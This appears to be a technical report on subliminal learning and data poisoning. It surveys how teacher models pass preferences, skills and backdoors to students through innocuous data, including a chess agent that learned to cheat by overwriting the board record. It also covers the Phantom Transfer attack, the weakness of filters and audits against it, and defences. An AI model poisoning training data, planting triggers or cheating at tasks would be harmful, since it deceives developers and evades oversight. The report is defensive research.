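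Asking a student model for its favourite animal is a crude test of whether it has picked up a trait from its teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the answer can't show whether the student has acquired the teacher's preference or just a tendency to mention the animal. There is some evidence for a real preference, since a student with a subliminal liking for cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. The trait can also change as it passes to the student. In tests with 30 colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often became more likely to name a related colour as well as, or instead of, the teacher's. A developer who tests only for the teacher's exact trait could miss this change.

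### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the role of the base model. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let Δ be the change that the teacher's own training made to them. Let f(θ) be the list of outputs that a model with weights θ gives on the student's training inputs. J is the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by

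f(θ₀ + Δ) − f(θ₀) ≈ JΔ

The student starts at θ₀ and learns to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. One step of gradient descent, with step size η, changes its weights by

δ = η · Jᵀ( f(θ₀ + Δ) − f(θ₀) ) ≈ η · JᵀJΔ

The inner product of two changes is positive when they point broadly the same way. Here it is

Δ · δ ≈ η · ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η · ‖JΔ‖²

which is a squared length and so is never negative. The inputs could be number lists, random noise or customer emails. If the student starts from different weights, however, the gap between its outputs and the teacher's reflects everything that differs between the two models. The gap is then no longer JΔ, and the argument fails.

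This guarantees little about any one trait, as a model with only two weights shows. Suppose its output on some input is w₁ + 2w₂, so J is (1, 2), and the teacher's training changed the weights by (3, −1). The teacher's output rises by 1, and the student's step is proportional to (1, 2). The inner product of (1, 2) with the teacher's change is 3 − 2 = 1, which is positive, but the student's second weight has moved in the opposite direction to the teacher's. If a trait depended on that weight alone, the student would have become less like its teacher in that trait. If the teacher's change had instead been (2, −1), its output on this input would have stayed the same and the student would have learned nothing. Training on many different inputs adds rows to J, so fewer changes to the teacher's weights leave its outputs on all those inputs the same, but some still can.

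The theorem also covers only one training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes it as a local result, because J changes as the student's weights change, and later steps may go in a different direction. In the paper's experiments with small networks, transfer grew as the teacher's weights moved away from the shared starting point, then declined as they moved farther still. The theorem does not apply directly to a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt, as in the main owl experiment, because that teacher has the same weights as the student and Δ is zero.

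Traits can still pass through unrelated data over long training runs. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues with a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has some extra outputs with no assigned purpose. They trained the teacher on digits, then trained the student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student recognised 75.16% of digits when it started from the teacher's initial weights and 9.52%, about the level of guessing, when it did not. At each step, the student's movement towards better digit recognition was small and noisy but nearly always positive. Li and colleagues argue that the noise averages out over many steps while the useful part accumulates. Their argument assumes that J changes slowly, which is plausible for short fine-tuning but less plausible for a long run.

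Zhang and Chen found a case where a trait hardly passed from teacher to student. They trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes while still reading digits correctly, then trained students only on the teachers' digit outputs. Students with a simple, narrow network made this mistake about 41% as often as their teachers. Students with a small convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, hardly made it at all. Simulated quantum networks passed on nearly all of the confusion.

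### How numbers could carry a preference

The theorem does not establish which features of a number list carry a liking for owls. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, which overlap more than their disagreements suggest.

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that some tokens are entangled, meaning that raising the probability of one also raises that of another. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens but represents its state with only a few thousand numbers, so it can't adjust the probability of each token separately. Raising the probability of "owl" might therefore raise that of "087". An owl-loving teacher would then write 087 slightly more often, and a student that learned to write 087 would also become more likely to say "owl". When the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B in its system prompt that it loved the number 23, its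 preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. They also found that the numbers linked to an animal were usually more common in lists from a teacher that liked that animal.

They then stopped the teacher from using low-probability tokens. This reduced transfer of the owl preference in GPT-4.1 nano from 60% to about 28%, so these tokens seem to contribute to the transfer but don't fully explain it. Schrodi and colleagues later removed entangled tokens from the data, and preferences still transferred.

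Schrodi and colleagues instead attributed the effect to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions in a list where an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would write different numbers. When they left those positions out of the student's loss, most of the transfer disappeared. This is good evidence about where the signal is, but it doesn't explain how a handful of digits changes a student's answers about animals.

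Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that someone adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues calculated the average effect of a system prompt:

v_teacher = average over x of [ h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x) ]

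Here h(s, x) is the model's activations when system prompt s comes before question x. A similar vector, v_student, is the average change in the student's activations from before training to after, with a neutral prompt both times. As training went on, the direction of v_student moved closer to that of v_teacher. For students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

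Removing v_teacher from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer, even with the owl or cat prompt in place. Adding v_teacher without either prompt produced transfer. Removing v_student's effect from a trained student eliminated more than half of the behaviour it had acquired.

This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred best to Qwen2.5-7B were generally those that a steering vector could induce in the original model. Neither steering nor training on the numbers had any effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. The account also suggests why it is usually safe to train a student whose base model differs from the teacher's. Different models represent owls by different directions in their activations, so the traces that one model's owl direction leaves in a list of digits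 don't match another model's owl direction. In one test, steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

Blank and colleagues don't claim a complete explanation. Some of the behaviour remained after they removed v_student, and the results were less clear when they trained for ten passes through the data instead of two. But their account is the best tested for simple, prompted traits, because they changed the proposed cause and found that the effect changed too.

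The fourth account, by Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, concerns probabilities, with no reference to a model's internal activations. It starts from the observation that a model's log-probability for an answer r, given a system prompt s and a question p, is approximately an inner product of two vectors:

log Pr(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

One vector depends only on the system prompt and the other only on the question and answer. With ∅ for an empty prompt, the effect of the prompt on one answer is then

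log Pr(r | s, p) − log Pr(r | ∅, p) ≈ ⟨φ(s) − φ(∅), ψ(p, r)⟩

A positive score means that a model would be more likely to give the answer if told to love owls. An owl-loving teacher's number lists must have a positive score on average, because the average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's distributions with and without the prompt. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes with the same title, explain that fine-tuning moves the model in the direction of the sum of the examples' vectors. Slight tilts in individual examples can therefore add up to a large change in the model.

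Suppose each example contributes 0.01 in the owl direction on average, plus random variation of about 1. Over 100 examples, this bias adds up to 1 and the random variation to about 10, so the random variation hides the bias. Over a million examples, the bias adds up to 10,000 and the random variation to about 1,000. Someone who reads twenty examples, or gives them to a judging model, has almost no chance of noticing the bias.

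Aden-Ali and colleagues used the score to filter ordinary preference data, keeping the pairs of answers that scored highest for a chosen system prompt. They then trained students on those pairs without the prompt. The students took on animal preferences, the persona of an evil ruler, or a habit of answering in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. Selection alone passed on these traits, without a teacher having to write anything. The furniture shop's judging model also selects training data, so if it has a trait, it could conceivably bias the selection in the same way, though probably much less than a score designed for the purpose.

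These effects also crossed between model families, which seems to contradict the owl experiments. This is probably because most models represent the meanings and connotations of sentences in similar ways, while the pattern in a list of digits is mostly specific to one model. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports transfer between families through normal-looking text, and the section on filtering covers a related attack, Phantom Transfer. Using a different base model therefore protects well against the owl effect, but not against every hidden influence.

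There is evidence that several of these accounts are partly right. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* studied teachers that favoured one answer letter in multiple-choice tests. Masking divergence tokens cut the transfer to a quarter of its original level, entanglement predicted which letters transferred best, and the bias corresponded to a direction in the student's activations. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) added random noise to the weights that a teacher and student shared, and the transfer became stronger. This fits the idea that accidental connections in the weights, such as the one between owls and 087, carry much of the signal.

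### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A preference for owls is simple enough to produce with a prompt, so owl experiments can't show whether more complicated traits transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested two skills, a backdoor and a tendency to cheat. Apart from one test with an NVIDIA student, the teacher and student in each experiment came from the same Qwen model. The students learned either from sampled text or from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. These probabilities carry more information than the text, and NVIDIA used the same kind of signal for its smaller Nemotron 3.5 model.

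| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison | Student trained on sampled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random network (R²) | 0.92 | 0.38 | Original model: almost no valid answers | 0.00 |
| Counting letters | 95.2% | 59.8% | Original model: 27.3% | 59.8% (the main test used sampled text) |
| Answering in French after a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | Male name or no name: 0.0% | 17.0% at best, with 50 times the data |
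| Cheating at chess | Nearly every game | 58.3% | Original model: 10.9% | Not tested |

For the first task, the researchers created a small neural network with 420 random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. Nothing like it could have been in the original model's training data. They trained the teacher on 50,000 examples, then had it continue 250,000 lists of words and answer 10,000 general instructions. They filtered out digits and any words from the task's instructions, and removed the same kinds of token from the probabilities given to the student.

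R² is the share of variation in the correct answers that a model's predictions account for. It is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The student scored 0.38. A straight-line formula fitted to the real answers scored 0.27, so the student had learned some of the network's curved behaviour from word lists. But this was the best result from three random networks. On the other two, the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the straight-line formulas. Even those scores are surprising, because the students, unlike the formulas, had no real examples.

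The student trained on sampled text scored 0.00, but it learned to answer with four whole numbers, which the original model did only 3 times in 3,000. Sampled text can apparently pass on a simple habit, such as an answer format, when it can't pass on a precise skill.

The letter-counting result is closer to ordinary practice. The model had to count a given letter in a list of 11 to 13 words, which the original model did correctly 27.3% of the time. The researchers trained a teacher to do this well, collected its answers to 11,000 general instructions, and removed anything about spelling or counting letters. A student trained on this text reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. The higher figure, 59.8%, came from fine-tuning only the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, in both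 teacher and student. Dubiński and colleagues say this isn't standard practice, so 44.1% is probably a better guide to what a developer might see.

The skill did not pass to a different base model. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on the control's, though it reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

These skills are hard for the steering-vector account to explain. No system prompt that the researchers tried came close to either result. They also optimised a single steering vector directly on each task. On the random network, the vector matched the student on inputs like those in training, but when they added 0.5 to every input, its R² fell to 0.11, compared with 0.29 for the student. In letter counting, the vector reached 48.8% accuracy but got no counts above ten right, while the student got 11.1% of them right.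 Subliminal learning can evidently transfer more than a constant shift at one layer, although such a shift may still explain the owl results.

A student can learn a backdoor from data that contains neither the trigger nor its effect. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, ordinary backdoors seldom spread from a poisoned teacher, because the student's developer rarely asked questions that contained the trigger. However, Dubiński and colleagues spread a backdoor through number sequences, written by teachers they had trained to answer in French when a prompt mentioned a female name. Three students trained on the teachers' probabilities answered in French for 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of prompts with female names, and never for male names. The backdoor also worked for names that hadn't been in the teachers' training data.

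An attacker would find this hard to rely on. The researchers kept only the half of the sequences most characteristic of each teacher, which left about 90,000. A test with sampled text and a different kind of teacher used 4.5 million sequences, and the student first answered in French after about 3.4 million. Its rate of French answers later peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. When the researchers fine-tuned all the layers of both models rather than only the attention layers, with other settings the same, the rate never exceeded 1.0%, even with the teacher's probabilities.

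The last trait was cheating at chess. The agent played a strong program and could win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the record of the board. The researchers found a steering vector that made the teacher cheat in nearly every game and win 90.6% of them. They then trained three students on the teacher's probabilities as it wrote 100,000 number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of games and won 43.2% on average. Each figure comes from only 64 games, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points, but the gap from the original model, which tried to cheat in 10.9% of games, is much larger than that. The control students, whose teachers had either no steering vector or a random one, tried in at most 7.3%, so training on number sequences doesn't by itself make a model cheat.

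This is the most worrying of the four results because the student acted on the trait in a long task with tools. A developer who looked through the training data would have found only numbers.

### How much depends on the settings

Subliminal learning is easy to disrupt, at least in small open models. Most of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a correction:

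W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are thin matrices, r is their rank, and α scales the correction. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has almost 17 million weights, but a rank-8 correction to it has only 65,536.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank, which varied by animal, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of animal preferences with full fine-tuning. But these results depend on the training settings, so developers who don't use LoRA can't rely on them. With a learning rate suited to each rank and a few hundred thousand different examples instead of 10,000, preferences transfer at every rank. Full fine-tuning also transfers them, though it may need up to a million examples. Large developers often have that much data from one teacher.

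The system prompt makes a larger difference. Nief and colleagues trained student models to favor wolves using Qwen's usual system prompt, which begins by identifying the model as Qwen. At the best LoRA rank, the students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Most of the effect came from the correction that LoRA applied at the word "Qwen", so the name seems to have acted as a trigger.

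A company that fine-tunes a support agent will often use the same system prompt in training and in service, and Nief and colleagues usually saw the strongest trait transfer when the prompts matched. An outside auditor might test the model with a different prompt, or none, and miss the trait.

Other results are similarly mixed. Blank and colleagues got transfer only with optimisers such as Adam that adjust the step size for each weight, not with plain gradient descent, but most developers of language models use Adam or something like it. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, and the bias towards one answer letter moved by at most about 10 percentage points in any of eight models. By contrast, in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) produced the effect with seven new kinds of task. They did this while developing a way to recover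 an unknown trait from weight changes, which the section on testing the trained model covers.

The strength of the transfer also depends on the kind of text. Li and colleagues gave a Qwen teacher a preference for cats and varied only what they asked it to write. Its students chose cats 90.8% of the time after training on numbers, 63.1% after gibberish and 34.3% after answers to medical questions, compared with about 3% for a model with no such training. Specialised text weakened the transfer considerably but did not prevent it.

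Nobody has shown that subliminal learning has caused harm in a commercial product. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that complex traits can transfer, not as an estimate of how often this happens. They note that production datasets are larger and more varied than theirs, and may contain material related to the trait, which could strengthen transfer.

The furniture shop probably has little reason to worry about traits passing through the purchased answers, since the rented teacher is unlikely to share a base model with the agent and the reseller supplies only text. The agent's own logs could be a greater concern. Suppose the shop discovers that its agent has a bad habit and retrains the original base model on old conversations, after deleting every one that shows the habit. The faulty agent is then the teacher and the clean model is the student. Both come from the same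 base, which is the main condition under which a trait can survive filtering, though no experiment described here tested this kind of repair.

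## Filtering and reading the training data

Deleting every conversation that shows a bad habit is a simple form of data filtering. Most developers filter generated data before they train on it, and some do no other checks. Filters reliably find harmful text that someone could have described in advance, but they are much less effective when no single example looks wrong. In 2026, one group of researchers poisoned a dataset and couldn't filter the poison out, even after giving the filter an exact description of how they had inserted it.

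### What each filter assumes

The simplest filters search for fixed strings or patterns, such as a banned word, a web address or a number in the format of a bank card. They need little computation, and their rejections are easy to explain. But they depend on the developer being able to list the harmful wording beforehand, and removing that wording may not remove its effect. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a distillation experiment with a public blocklist of 403 terms. The experimenters left the 55 listed terms that were single tokens out of the student's loss, so the student wasn't trained on them directly. Five toxic words on the list still became at least a thousand times more likely than before, because related tokens that weren't on the list carried the signal. The experimenters had picked words with many unlisted related tokens,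 so a typical word might transfer less.

A word-frequency filter needs no list. It compares how often each word occurs in the suspect data and in a reference set:

ratio(w) = f_suspect(w) / ( f_reference(w) + λ/N )

Here f is a word's share of the words in a dataset, N is the size of the reference set, and λ is a constant, often 1, that prevents division by zero. The filter removes every example containing a word with a high ratio. Suppose an odd trigger word occurs 250 times in the furniture shop's 7.5 million words of purchased answers and never in a reference set of the same length. Its ratio is 250, while an ordinary word's is close to 1. The method assumes that the poisoned examples repeat the same words and that the two datasets are otherwise alike.

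A language model acting as judge can check the meaning of an example. Given the shop's rules on returns, it could detect a refund for a sofa bought 60 days ago, which no word count would reveal. But it normally reads one example at a time, so it can find only faults visible within a single example, and it works best when told what to look for.

Outlier detection uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The spectral-signatures method finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and removes the examples that lie farthest along it. Activation clustering sorts the examples into groups and looks for a suspicious group. Both methods work without a description of the attack, but they assume that the poisoned examples are a minority and differ from the rest.

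A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of good and bad data. The guardrail models that performed unevenly on agent traces are trained classifiers. This approach relies on new attacks resembling those in the training set.

Paraphrasing keeps every answer but has another model reword it. This assumes that the harm is in the wording and not the meaning, and that the rewriting model adds no trait of its own. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), student models learned an animal preference from a teacher's paraphrases, although strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Teacher and student were the same model in these tests, so a developer who paraphrases should use a trusted model from a different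 family than the student's.

### Attacks that filters catch

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) first tried the filters in *Phantom Transfer* on other researchers' published attacks. In one, the poisoned examples contain the made-up word "BadMagick". A word-frequency filter found all of them and flagged nothing else. A judging model given no information about the attack also found all of them. It flagged 6% of the other examples too, but these were harmful for other reasons.

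Some less obvious attacks also failed. One dataset consists of facts that together describe Adolf Hitler and lead a model to adopt his persona. A word-frequency filter that compared the dataset with a clean version found every poisoned example, and so did a judge given a description of the attack. In another dataset, the poisoned examples are about Israeli dishes. The word-frequency filter found none of them, but the informed judge found all.

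The researchers also rebuilt two attacks by Davies and colleagues, which hide the answer to a multiple-choice question in an innocent reply, such as the name of a flower. When given the code, a judge removed all 1,035 poisoned examples in each test and kept all 1,035 clean ones. The task was fairly easy, because the clean examples asked for the answer in a different format, and the judge could have told the two apart by format alone.

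### Phantom Transfer

For their own attack, Draganov and colleagues imagined a company that fine-tunes a model to give short answers. The questions came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, and the teacher model was Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They told the teacher to be brief and to favour one of four arbitrarily chosen targets: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom.

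The researchers then removed explicit references to the target. They searched for about 100 patterns per target and had GPT-5.1-mini read each answer three times, and they discarded the answer if the model found even slight favour toward the target in any reading. It seemed that a model could learn only brevity from the remaining data. In the pro-UK set, for example, one answer converts 15 °C to 59° and another calls an API "a software intermediary".

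They trained four students on this data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. They asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favorite country". The narrower success rate is the share of answers that named the target. The broader rate also includes answers that named something closely related, such as Ireland for the United Kingdom or Christianity for Catholicism.

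Students named the target in an average of 51% of answers when Gemma-3 was the teacher and 37% when GPT-4.1 was. Students trained on short answers that the same teachers wrote without the hidden instruction almost never named it. GPT-4.1 didn't pass on a liking for Stalin, perhaps because it resisted the role. The poisoned students rarely named the target as their *least* favourite, so they had learned more than to mention the target often.

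Subliminal learning from number lists mostly fails between different base models, but this attack worked across model families. With Gemma-3 as the teacher, Llama-3.1-8B named Reagan 74% of the time and Qwen3-14B 96%, but the newer Gemma-4-12B only 6%. Draganov and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the same associations in pre-training.

### Eleven defences

The researchers tested eleven defences on the data from Gemma-3. One was a baseline that deleted 10% of the examples at random. Four were an ordinary and an informed version of a word-frequency filter and of a judge. The informed filter used a clean copy of the same dataset as its reference, and the informed judge had information about the target and how the attack worked. The other six were paraphrasing by GPT-5.1-mini, four kinds of outlier detection, and a classifier trained on poisoned examples for the same targets.

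No word filter or judge found more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The informed word filter found 4.3% to 5.4%, depending on the target, and the informed judge found 1.4% to 5.8%. The table gives the narrower success rate for two students after some of the defences.

| Student and target | 10% deleted at random | Informed word filter | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
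| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1, UK | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, UK | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

Each figure comes from one training run and about 50 answers, so a difference of 10 points means little. The averages over all four students and four targets are more reliable: 0.56 after random deletion, 0.53 after the informed word filter, 0.48 after the informed judge and 0.36 after paraphrasing.

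Paraphrasing was the best of these. It cut GPT-4.1 mini's rate for Reagan from 0.78 to 0.24 and GPT-4.1's rate for Stalin from 0.33 to 0.08, but it never brought a student's rate down to that of a student trained on clean data.

The outlier methods left attack success rates for GPT-4.1 mini between 30% and 82%. The classifier had picked the correct class out of five only 30 to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. For the UK attack, it left only 4,266 examples, and the student still named the UK 36% of the time.

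### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose the shop's 50,000 purchased answers all come from a teacher with a hidden preference for the United Kingdom, and the shop runs the fully informed judge. The judge detects 5.8% of them, so it removes 2,900 and leaves 47,100. Deleting a tenth of the data at random would remove 5,000. In the experiments, GPT-4.1's broader success rate for the UK was 0.64 after filtering by the informed judge and 0.60 after random deletion.

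A much better filter might not have helped either. If a share s of a dataset is poisoned, and a filter flags a fraction d of the poisoned examples and f of the clean ones, the share after filtering is

s′ = s(1 − d) / [ s(1 − d) + (1 − s)(1 − f) ]

When s is 1, even a good filter leaves s′ at 1 unless it removes everything. This matters because the success of Phantom Transfer depends on the share of examples that are poisoned. In tests with Catholicism as the target, 2,000 poisoned answers among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. By contrast, the attacks that Souly and colleagues studied depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, so removing half of them could noticeably weaken those attacks.

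Filtering can help more when the data mixes poisoned and clean examples, but only if the filter flags a much larger share of the poisoned examples than of the clean ones. The ordinary word filter flagged 5.1% of the pro-UK examples and 3.6% of the examples in a clean dataset. At these rates, filtering 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean answers would leave 3,796 poisoned and 5,784 clean, which would lower the poisoned share from 40% to 39.6%.

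### Why the judge found so little

The examples that the informed judge did flag show how hard the bias is to spot. The teacher had named tea and rain when asked for two liquids, and had included blackcurrants among fruits rich in vitamin C. It had written the equation of a line as y = mx + c, the form that British schools use. In the Catholic set, it had completed a rhyme for "fire" and "spire" with "choir". No sensible reviewer would reject a dataset over any one of these. The judge flagged 5.8% of the pro-UK answers, so someone who read twenty of them would have a 70% chance of seeing at least one that the judge had flagged, but would probably not find it suspicious.

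The data that openly expressed the preference wasn't the most effective at passing it on, either. In a separate test, the researchers steered Gemma-3-4B by adding a vector to its activations instead of using a system prompt, and they didn't filter the answers. Some of the pro-Catholic answers to a question about visiting the zoo praised God's creation. Yet students trained on such data named the target or a close relative less than 20% of the time in most tests, and never more than 26%. The researchers found this confusing. The result suggests that a filter can remove the obvious statements and still leave the data that passes on the preference.

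The researchers made detection harder by using GPT-5.1-mini both to clean the poisoned data and to judge it afterwards, because the cleaning had already removed most of what the model could recognise. A different judge might find more, but a real attacker can also test poisoned data against the defender's filter or a similar one. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful training data can pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses and still make a small research model misaligned.

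### How far the result applies

Almost all the datasets were wholly poisoned, except in the tests that varied the share of poison and in the version with a trigger. This is realistic for a company that buys all its answers from one supplier, but much less so for a web corpus, where an attacker controls a small part. Full poisoning also made the test unfair to outlier detection, which looks for an unusual minority and can't find one when every example comes from the same poisoned teacher. Outlier detection might do better on mixed data.

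The effect also depended on how open the questions were. After training on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open questions, such as requests for a story, Gemma-3 named Catholicism more than half the time. With 5,000 poisoned answers to moderately open questions, the rate stayed below 20%. A question with one right answer leaves the teacher little room to express anything else. Poisoned answers to such narrow questions still added to the effect when the researchers mixed them with poisoned answers to open questions.

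An attacker can't count on success with every target. The researchers tried 30 public figures, using 10,000 answers for each. In the largest student, Gemma-3-27B, the success rate rose by at least 10 percentage points for 11 of them, including Neil Armstrong and Marie Curie. It didn't rise at all for Pablo Picasso or George Orwell. Models that were already favorable toward a person tended to be easier to influence, though this pattern was weak in the largest student.

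Training on poisoned answers from Gemma-3 also lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. It scored 0.56 after training on Gemma-3's clean answers, but only 0.23 to 0.36 after training on the poisoned ones. As with the poisoned agents, a developer without a clean run for comparison could miss this drop. The drop was smaller when GPT-4.1 was the teacher, from 0.70 to between 0.56 and 0.63.

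Nobody tested whether human reviewers could find the poison. Draganov and colleagues read some examples and thought the answers looked harmless, but they knew how hard they had worked to make them look that way. A person who reads thousands of answers in one sitting might notice a British tone that a judge reading them one by one would miss. The answers were also very short. Longer answers might give a teacher more room for hints and a reviewer more to notice, and we can't tell from the experiments which effect would be larger.

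### The version with a trigger

Draganov and colleagues also made a version in which the preference appears only after a trigger. They slanted the questions slightly towards Reagan and the answers slightly towards Catholicism, and removed explicit references to both. Half of the 50,000 examples were clean.

The students named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when a question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz, or gave no particular context. Mentioning the United States had a smaller effect. The pattern persisted despite both the informed judge and paraphrasing. When the researchers swapped the two subjects, so that Catholicism was the trigger and Reagan the preference, the attack worked much worse.

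This version is harder to dismiss as an artefact of wholly poisoned data. It also means a filter has to examine the questions as well as the answers.

### What the audits found

The researchers then audited the trained students with Petri, an automated auditor in which one model questions the model being tested and another scores the conversation. Petri barely distinguished the students from a clean model. With its standard instructions, it gave the four pro-Reagan students between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, compared with 6.4 for an unpoisoned Gemma-3.

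Direct questions worked better. The researchers asked each student about its favourite thing, its loyalties, and what it should remember to mention or leave out. A GPT-5 judge flagged something as off in 100% of the evaluations of poisoned students and 30% of those of the clean control. The control was a Gemma-3 model, so part of the gap may come from ordinary differences between models for the three poisoned students that were not Gemma-3 models.

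The judge rarely worked out what was wrong. It mentioned Reagan in 40% of its explanations for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma-3, and none for the other two students. If one model in a hundred had such a preference, a test with these rates would also raise about 30 false alarms for each correct one.

Direct questioning did much worse on the students with the trigger. The judge flagged 20% of evaluations as suspicious for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 mini and none for OLMo-2, compared with 10% for the control. It flagged 80% for Gemma-3, but it never identified a backdoor in any student or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. For open models, the researchers also supplied the first words of the answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. This flagged every evaluation of the pro-Reagan OLMo-2 but only 10% for the version with the trigger, below the control's 40%.

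### Reading the dataset as a whole

A tilt that is too small to see in one answer can still show up in the total. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, developed a method called SALVE that looks for it across a whole dataset. It searches for the system prompt s that best explains the data, which is the one with the lowest value of

L(s) = average over the data of [ −log p(answer | question, s) ]

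If the teacher wrote the answers under a hidden prompt and nobody filtered them afterwards, that prompt should in theory score best. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so SALVE first optimises a list of numbers that takes the place of the prompt's words. It then has the model describe this artificial prompt in plain language, building the description one sentence at a time and keeping the sentences that fit the data best.

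A Qwen model instructed to love a particular animal generated the test data, which consisted of 10,000 number lists for each of four animals. In 18 of 20 runs, SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal. For the cat data, it described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". For comparison, GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts over many rounds, using some of the examples and the scores of its earlier proposals. It never named the animal in 20 runs. One of its proposals described a strict solver of number puzzles, which is a reasonable description of each list taken by itself.

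SALVE sometimes recovered the animal from data that had not changed the student's preference, so a positive result is a reason to question the source but doesn't prove that the data would do harm. In the main tests, SALVE ran on the same model that had written the data, which the shop couldn't do with a rented teacher. It did recover traits across different models from preference data that the researchers had selected to teach flattery or misalignment. But it could fail if the teacher's trait came from fine-tuning and no prompt describes it well.

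Even a good reading of one dataset may not predict the result of training on a mixture. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect of its own can create a backdoor once a developer adds similar clean data. A trial run on a new supplier's answers alone could therefore be falsely reassuring, so the developer should also test the final mixture.

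### Which filters are worth running

Keyword and word-frequency filters take almost no resources to run, and they catch attackers who use a fixed trigger or command. The shop should run them on every delivery and every weekly batch. Earlier batches from the same source make a better reference set than a general public dataset, because they have fewer harmless differences from the new data that could set off the filter. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, the word filter often flagged examples just because they contained code.

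A judging model is worth its higher cost when the developer can write down what is forbidden. For the shop, these would be the rules on returns, the refund limit and the handling of addresses. A general instruction to look for anything suspicious is less useful, because in these experiments it led the judge to flag random passwords and a headline about an actor's death.

Outlier detection suits the 4,000 agent traces, which draw on many websites, better than it suits answers from a single teacher. A classifier makes sense after an incident has supplied real examples to train it on. Paraphrasing is a reasonable precaution for open-ended text from a supplier the developer has doubts about. Paraphrasing can change a price or a date, so the checks for factual errors should run afterward.

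Even an imperfect filter forces an attacker to supply more poisoned examples. To get n of them past a filter with detection rate d, the attacker has to supply about n/(1 − d). Getting 250 through takes about 265 at a detection rate of 5.8%, 2,500 at 90% and 25,000 at 99%. This is a real obstacle for someone who has to place documents on other people's websites, but not for a supplier who writes the entire dataset.

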